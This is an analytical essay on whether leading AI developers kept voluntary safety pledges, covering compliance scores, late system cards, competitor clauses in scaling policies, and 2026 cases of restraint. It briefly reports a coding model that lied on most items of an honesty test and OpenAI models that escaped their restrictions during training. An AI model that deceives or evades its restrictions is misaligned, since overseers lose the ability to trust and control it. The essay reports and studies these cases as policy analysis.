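Leading AI developers have made two large joint safety pledges, one at the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their conduct since then is more direct evidence about companies than experiments with online volunteers. Researchers found public evidence that the White House signatories had done about half of what they promised. Ten of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul pledge have published the safety framework it required, one of them six months late. A watchdog group accuses three of the ten of later breaking their own rules.

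### The White House pledge

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple did so in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as "an important bridge to government action".

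The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. They set no deadline, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they complied. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight promises. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, and Apple scored lowest at 13.

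| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users to recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and proper uses | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers | 53% |
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts | 35% |
| Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
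| Help outsiders to find and report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The paper has two averages for the promise to protect weights because it gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence that they protected their weights. The average for labelling AI-made content is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84 per cent.

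The answers to individual questions reveal more than the averages. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published safety evaluations. All 16 counted as members of a forum for exchanging safety information because belonging to a large government consortium was enough to qualify. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models directly.

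A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept a promise. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The promises were so vague that the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

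The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the rest. Durkheim would expect members of a common body to behave better, but the forum had no authority over them. Its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to test models and write reports. Wang and colleagues did not examine how the companies had behaved before joining.

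### The Seoul pledge

The Seoul pledge was more demanding and had a deadline. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to:

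- assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they had chosen them;
- describe how they would keep risks below the thresholds, and not develop or release a model at all if they could not (a promise that several have since weakened in their own frameworks);
- follow these rules, and assign people and resources to the work;
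- be open about how they did all this, including what part governments and other outsiders played.

AI developers gave themselves some discretion in their pledges. They pledged to use independent testers "as appropriate", and could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen and from two of the four companies that joined later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

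xAI met the deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders, writes Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's monitoring. The company then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The fuller version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August.

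### Following the frameworks

xAI's August framework barred the company from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks dishonesty may be more dangerous in coding models because they often act on their own.

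OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity abilities. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

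The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's tests applied, and later said that Google had run additional tests and found the update safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on that model.

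All three disputes are about what a rule meant or when it applied, which is the kind of gap Durkheim found in contracts. In each case, the company that wrote the rule also interpreted it, and nobody could overrule the company before it released the model.

The wording of many frameworks makes breaches hard to identify. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored nothing for internal audits, which could at least show a company's board whether staff were following the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) examined whether five companies had carried out their frameworks. The researchers judged that two substantially had and one was still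 doing so, but they could not tell for the other two. The two best ratings relied on the companies' own answers to a survey.

### Safety reports that came after the product

Signatories of both pledges promised to report publicly on their models. Developers usually do this in a system card or model card, a document describing how they tested a model and what they found. On 25 March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing one. Google's head of product for Gemini said this was because the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

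In early April, Google said a safety report on its latest AI model was coming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It published a six-page model card about three weeks after the model's release and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. But Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, which cites TIME magazine.

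Google could defend the late access by citing the words "as appropriate". The missing report is harder to defend, because in 2023 Google promised one for every major release more powerful than existing models. Even so, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. Without that definition, a company can call a release a preview and publish the report only when the preview ends.

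Other developers had similar lapses that year:

- **OpenAI** released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Both pledges cover only the most capable models, so this answer has some support in the text.
- **Meta** published a card for Llama 4 that critics found too short and vague.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The company now states in xAI's *Trust & Safety* that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models.

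Journalists and campaigners write about missing reports and rarely about punctual ones, so these cases can't show how often developers are late.

Government testing also began slowly. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let Britain test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Leading American developers have since given a US government centre early access to their models.

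### Grades in 2026

The broadest recent assessment is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

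| | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D | F |
| **Z.ai** | D− (0.88) | D | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | D | F |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

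Four companies got a lower grade than in the previous edition, and only Meta got a higher one. Some of these changes mean little, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on harmful incidents and military work, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less evidence about it.

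Existential safety was the weakest area. It covers a company's plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, its controls on models it uses internally, and its safety research. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies and described the industry's efforts as "entirely inadequate". These grades measure how well prepared the companies are, not whether they kept their pledges. Neither pledge required a plan for controlling AI more capable than people, and a company could meet all its Seoul commitments and still get a D.

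### How far to trust the index

Axios points out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute chose the indicators and the reviewers, who assigned the grades. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls.

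The index may also be unfair to Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that the index scored companies partly on self-governance, which is less common in China, where developers rely more on regulation. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to compensate.

The index is most useful for its evidence. Anyone can check whether Mistral has published a framework, whatever they think of the institute. The grades are matters of judgment, because a reviewer choosing between a C+ and a B for Anthropic has to decide what a responsible company should do.

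SaferAI, the research group behind Stelling and colleagues' study, also ranked Anthropic first. Anthropic's framework scored 34 per cent on 65 criteria, while the median was 18 per cent and the lowest score was Cohere's 8 per cent. This ranking is only partly independent of the institute's, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own section on frameworks. Wang and colleagues provide a better check because they assessed different promises, with different questions and scorers. They also found OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta, so the rough order probably doesn't depend on the institute's views.

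But all three assessments rely mainly on what companies disclose, so they would underrate a careful but secretive company. Developers are due to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If those auditors get access to internal records, they could check things that no index can, such as how well a company protects its model weights.

### Which promises did companies keep?

If incentives decide what developers do, they should keep promises that take little effort and are easy to see, and neglect those that take more effort or are hard to check. The White House scores partly fit this pattern. Describing a model's abilities and joining a forum take little effort, and every company did both. Far fewer showed that they had tested their models or secured their weights.

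Companies sometimes neglect even promises that are cheap and easy to check. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are fairly cheap and work only if people know about them, yet half the companies scored zero on that promise. Some developers have also taken expensive measures. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. When a promise is hard to check, a company may score low because it didn't report what it did, so the scores can't show whether companies neglect such promises more often.

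The timing of the disclosures fits the incentive view better. Google and OpenAI published their reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research only after releasing the products, and xAI published its framework only after its deadline. Requiring a report before release can delay a product, which puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals are close. After release, the company only has to do the work of writing the report, but the report is less useful because people are already using the model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies feel more pressure than before to be first, and that standards are slipping across the industry. That is an expert's opinion, and poor planning could also explain the late reports.

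### Would they have done it anyway?

The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had their own reasons to do it. A developer that protects its model weights keeps rivals from stealing its most valuable asset. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have caused them to start.

The best evidence that a pledge changed anything is the rush of frameworks published around the Paris deadline. xAI's draft was full of placeholders, and a company has little reason to publish such a document unless it has promised to publish something by a certain date. The pledge may therefore have led companies to write frameworks, or to write them sooner. But it didn't have this effect on Mistral or Zhipu, and it is much harder to tell whether it made any company's models safer.

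Pledges also gave critics a standard to hold companies to. The British lawmakers could quote Google's own words in PauseAI's letter *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). Bicchieri would call this a normative expectation backed by some blame. It is unclear whether the blame influenced Google, which had already promised a report before the press coverage and published the long version two months before the letter.

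No study has compared companies that signed with similar companies that didn't, or measured what signatories did before and after signing. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law made chemical companies report their emissions whether or not they had joined. Nobody collects comparable figures on how long AI developers test their models or how often they delay one. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed both pledges or at least the Seoul one, which leaves few companies to compare them with.

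## How pledges to pause became conditional on rivals

The leading developers' safety frameworks now contain competitor clauses. Under these clauses, promises to hold back a dangerous model, like the promise in the Seoul pledge, depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because the company has published the old wording, the new wording and its reasons.

### The promise of 2023

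Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, specified the protections required at each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Because the promise covered training as well as release, Anthropic would have had to stop building any model it could not make safe, even one it never meant to sell.

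In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the old policy had also committed it to make its own models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did the same. Bicchieri would call that commitment a moral rule rather than a norm. It could have obliged Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

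Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for developers differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and test its models for harmful tendencies. It recommends a much higher standard for developers. They should make a strong argument that nobody, including the company's own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state, could use the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic could carry out all of its plans and still have a model that failed this standard.

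The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It calls them targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

Anthropic may go ahead with a model even when it believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk. It can argue that its own models add little to the danger rivals have already created, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. Its risk report must then cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

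### When Anthropic still has to wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes an appendix on competitors. The appendix, quoted below, describes three situations in which the company accepts further duties.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **In the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
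| **Rivals with strong measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. | Reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do, as far as it can tell. | Yes, until it does so. |
| **General improvement.** It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it. | Not necessarily. |

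In a close race, when competitive pressure is greatest, the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if one competitor is careless or if Anthropic can't tell whether its competitors are careful.

When Anthropic is in the lead, it is obliged to wait only as long as it can do so without losing that lead. If its nearest competitor were four months behind, Anthropic could be free to continue in less than four months, whether or not it had solved the safety problem. The delay could still be useful, but its length would depend on the competitor's speed rather than on the danger.

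Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. When it revised the policy in April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But a company doesn't need a policy to be free to pause, and nobody could accuse it of breaking its word if it chose not to.

### When is a model highly capable?

The duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

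Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Fitting two such years into one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because the yearly gains multiply.

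Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. In April the company specified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic's reason was that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution, so progress might never accelerate. But the change could also let a company automate much of its research without incurring the duties in the appendix.

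Version 3.4 still seems to have been in force in mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than an August risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update to keep humans in control of AI development.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

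Anthropic's current obligations are harder to determine. The appendix applies to highly capable models that a company has or will soon have, but Anthropic based its conclusion on a trend and didn't name a model. It said it was still evaluating the implications. Even if its next model counts as highly capable, Anthropic has to delay that model only if the company has a clear lead or can show that its close competitors are careful.

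### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

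Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

A developer that stops alone can still reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if its rivals continue. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops and the others' risks stay the same, it falls to 7.8 per cent. For the world to become less safe, as Anthropic fears, the loss of that developer's research and influence would have to add more than 1.8 percentage points to the risk from the other four. That could happen, especially if the developer that stopped was the most careful. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it,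 and gives no estimate.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He too is an interested party, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He says he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the policy's design, and had been pressing for the change for about a year. According to him, the revision was not a response to high risk from current models or to a recent realisation that strong regulation was unlikely.

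One flaw was that the policy punished Anthropic for reporting danger. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone until it had the required protections, which would probably have had to withstand hackers working for a state. The declaration could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good, so he felt pressure to conclude that its models were below those thresholds. He expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its risk reports without the automatic penalty.

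Karnofsky's second reason is the "grey zone", his term for a period when a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. When he wrote, Anthropic had been in this zone on biological weapons for more than nine months. At the higher thresholds, the old policy would in effect have required a pause as soon as such a period began. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

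Karnofsky also says he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would rather everyone be careful than everyone be careless. But he believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the game between two developers, such a company might value mutual carelessness at 3 and mutual care at 2, because a race gives it a chance to overtake. It would then have no reason to join an agreement, however well the others could enforce it.

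Karnofsky's view is in tension with the policy he helped to write, in which Anthropic describes a collective action problem that better coordination could in principle solve. The two views are compatible if most developers would prefer a joint slowdown but a few would not. But they lead to different remedies. Better information might be enough for developers who are waiting for one another, while a developer that wants to race would have to be compelled or paid to slow down. Karnofsky accepts that the situation could change and that a company might sometimes be right to pause alone, but he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a promise about them.

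### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company. When he accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, they told him that the policy was the explicit commitment he should hold it to. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had warned them that the company could not achieve such protection and would change the rule instead of pausing.

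Karnofsky now agrees with Habryka that Anthropic could not have met that standard in time without pausing. Karnofsky sees this as a reason to replace the standard, while Habryka thinks it shows that the company badly misjudged what it could do and that its staff dismissed people who pointed this out.

Karnofsky replies that escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning. Anthropic always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also quotes METR's original proposal for such policies, which allowed a developer to continue if it believed that the risks from other companies were unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own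 work was no longer safe.

The escape clause is therefore only a partial answer to the complaint. Because of it, careful readers had no reason to expect an unconditional pause. But METR's version was for emergencies and came with a public admission of danger, whereas Anthropic removed the general duty to pause while saying that its models did not yet pose a high risk. Karnofsky considered waiting to announce the new rules until the company needed the exception, but decided this would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

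He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. When another reader wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise, he thought this was probably partly true, but was surprised how few specific examples he had seen. Habryka's account of his conversations is one example, though it gives only one side.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises people had relied on, which made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later. Williams and Freund are more favourable, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment on paper that it won't follow.

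A more general objection is that a promise doesn't bind someone who can rewrite it. In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says that everything depends on trust. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need the consent of anyone who relied on the old one.

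Karnofsky answers that revising the policy takes considerable effort, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. A promise that takes a year to undo restrains the company in the meantime and gives critics time to respond. But Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then, at intervals of four to six weeks. Most of these changes were small or added oversight, but the July revision changed the threshold that the duties to delay depend on, four months before the company announced that it had met that threshold.

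### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers made safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic did. OpenAI included a competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The February 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework also made some safeguards depend on what other developers did, though Meta's did so only indirectly.

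| | How rivals matter | Conditions for using the clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | It must delay only if it has a clear lead, or strong evidence that all its close rivals contain the risk. | None outside those two cases. It must explain itself if it relies on a marginal risk analysis. |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | It may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable ones. | It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. |
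| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Whether it follows its framework "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar rules. | None stated in the clause. |
| **Meta, February 2025** | It stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it can't reduce the risk enough. | None. A rival's model may mean that Meta's is no longer unique. |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these. If two developers both followed it and had equally good safeguards, neither could relax first, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. Standards could fall only if a developer outside the arrangement was careless, but a single such developer would allow the others to lower their safeguards to just above its level, as long as they judged that this added little risk.

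Meta's test puts most of the burden on the first developer whose model makes a new kind of attack possible, because that developer has to stop. Once it or anyone else releases such a model, later developers can argue that releasing their own would make no difference. Each might be right that its own model adds little, even if an attacker benefits from having several to choose from.

Google DeepMind keeps the most discretion because it doesn't specify how many developers must adopt similar rules or who decides whether they have.

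### When every promise depends on the others

If every frontier developer promised to delay dangerous models as long as its rivals did the same, two situations would be stable, as in the stag hunt. Either all the developers are careful and can prove it, so their promises oblige them to stay careful, or all are careless and can race without breaking a promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, describes an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

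That is too pessimistic if the few developers who matter are all willing to pause. But each must also know whether the others are willing, and when they don't know, what happens depends on how their pledges are worded. The next table compares pledges worded like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for a developer without a clear lead.

| What it knows about its close rivals | Worded like OpenAI's | Worded like Anthropic's |
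|---|---|---|
| **All are careful** | It must be careful. | It must be careful. |
| **It can't tell** | It must be careful. | It has no duty to delay. |
| **One is careless** | It may relax, within limits. | It has no duty to delay. |

The two policies differ in the middle row, where a developer doesn't know whether its rivals are being careful, which is the usual situation. Under OpenAI's wording, the safeguards stay in place, but a rival that secretly cuts corners can exploit developers that don't. Under Anthropic's wording, a secretive rival gains less, but careful developers have to prove that they are careful before others owe them any restraint. Anthropic's new policy replaced a rule that applied unless the company made an exception with one that applies only after the company has found evidence about its rivals.

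Such evidence is hard to collect for several companies at once. Suppose there are five careful developers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of convincing any particular rival that it is careful. If these chances are independent, the chance that one developer is convinced about all four others is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. The chance that all five are convinced about each other is only 12 per cent, because that takes 20 such judgements. Raising the chance for each judgement to 99 per cent would raise this figure to 82 per cent.

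If one trusted auditor checked each developer and published the results, only five judgements would have to go well instead of 20. If each judgement has a 90 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all five developers are convinced would rise from 12 to 59 per cent.

A developer may also benefit from being careful before its promise requires it. In the stag hunt with a penalty of 1.5, a developer did better by being careful once it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. "Strong evidence" presumably means more than that. A developer that was 80 per cent confident that its rival would be careful would do better to be careful too, but a promise worded like Anthropic's might not yet require it.

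Promises of this kind are also better at preserving care than at starting it. If every developer is racing, there is no careful conduct to observe, so one of them has to slow down without being obliged to. Karnofsky doesn't expect the appendix to solve this problem. He describes it as a way for Anthropic to signal its intentions, and thinks its benefits and downsides are both fairly low. He says developers know too little about one another's safeguards, or even about the models their rivals use internally, so a stricter promise could force Anthropic into an expensive pause that nobody thought wise. But if the company became confident that it had prevented catastrophes from misaligned AI, he expects it would say so publicly and offer evidence to its rivals in private.

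Even an outsider with access to a company's private data has so far struggled to verify whether its models have crossed a threshold. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

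A competitor would see much less than METR did, because Anthropic's public reports omit information that could help other developers speed up. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it did not publish the forecasts behind that judgement. A rival that wanted to base its own restraint on Anthropic's would have had to trust the judgement without seeing them.

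## What happened when developers held back in 2026

The wording of a pledge doesn't show what a developer will do when restraint requires sacrifice. In 2026 Anthropic turned down military work and kept a powerful model from the public for months. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training after its models had escaped their restrictions. The heads of rival developers also agreed publicly that AI should advance more slowly. The companies that acted alone gave something up, though it is hard to tell how much, while developers have so far given up little as a result of their joint statements.

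### Refusing the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and, Axios reported, labelled the company a supply chain risk. By April the government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos*, so the company had put more at risk than a single contract.

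OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. It says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves the military a lot of freedom, including the freedom to surveil American citizens. Unlike the people who refused to trade a mouse's life, Anthropic could not be sure that refusing would prevent anything, because the military had another supplier.

The Defense Department reacted publicly to Anthropic's refusal, so nobody doubts that it happened, but how much it hurt the company's business is less clear. Claude gained users in the following days, and in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company might have grown even faster with all of the government's business, but the refusal did not do it severe damage.

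The dispute overlapped with Anthropic's decision to narrow its pledge to delay dangerous models. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking example because it had talked so much about safety. Anthropic's refusal is at least a partial counterexample. But both decisions fit a narrower claim, that a company finds it easier to keep an absolute rule when the likely loss is limited. Anthropic risked one very large customer by refusing, whereas it might have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused training for a long time.

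Anthropic held back while a rival went ahead, which is the hardest kind of restraint to achieve. But it held back on only two uses of models it had already built, and this didn't slow either company's research.

### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a limited group of partners, mostly technology and security firms, so they could fix important software first.

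Amodei later said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed this among nine decisions that cost the company money but made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

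Mythos came first on 17 of the 18 tests for which Anthropic published results, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026), but its margins varied. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 77.8 per cent, against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a set of difficult science questions, it beat Gemini by only 94.5 to 94.3. The technology writer Ramez Naam combined many tests and found that Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that comparison meant much.

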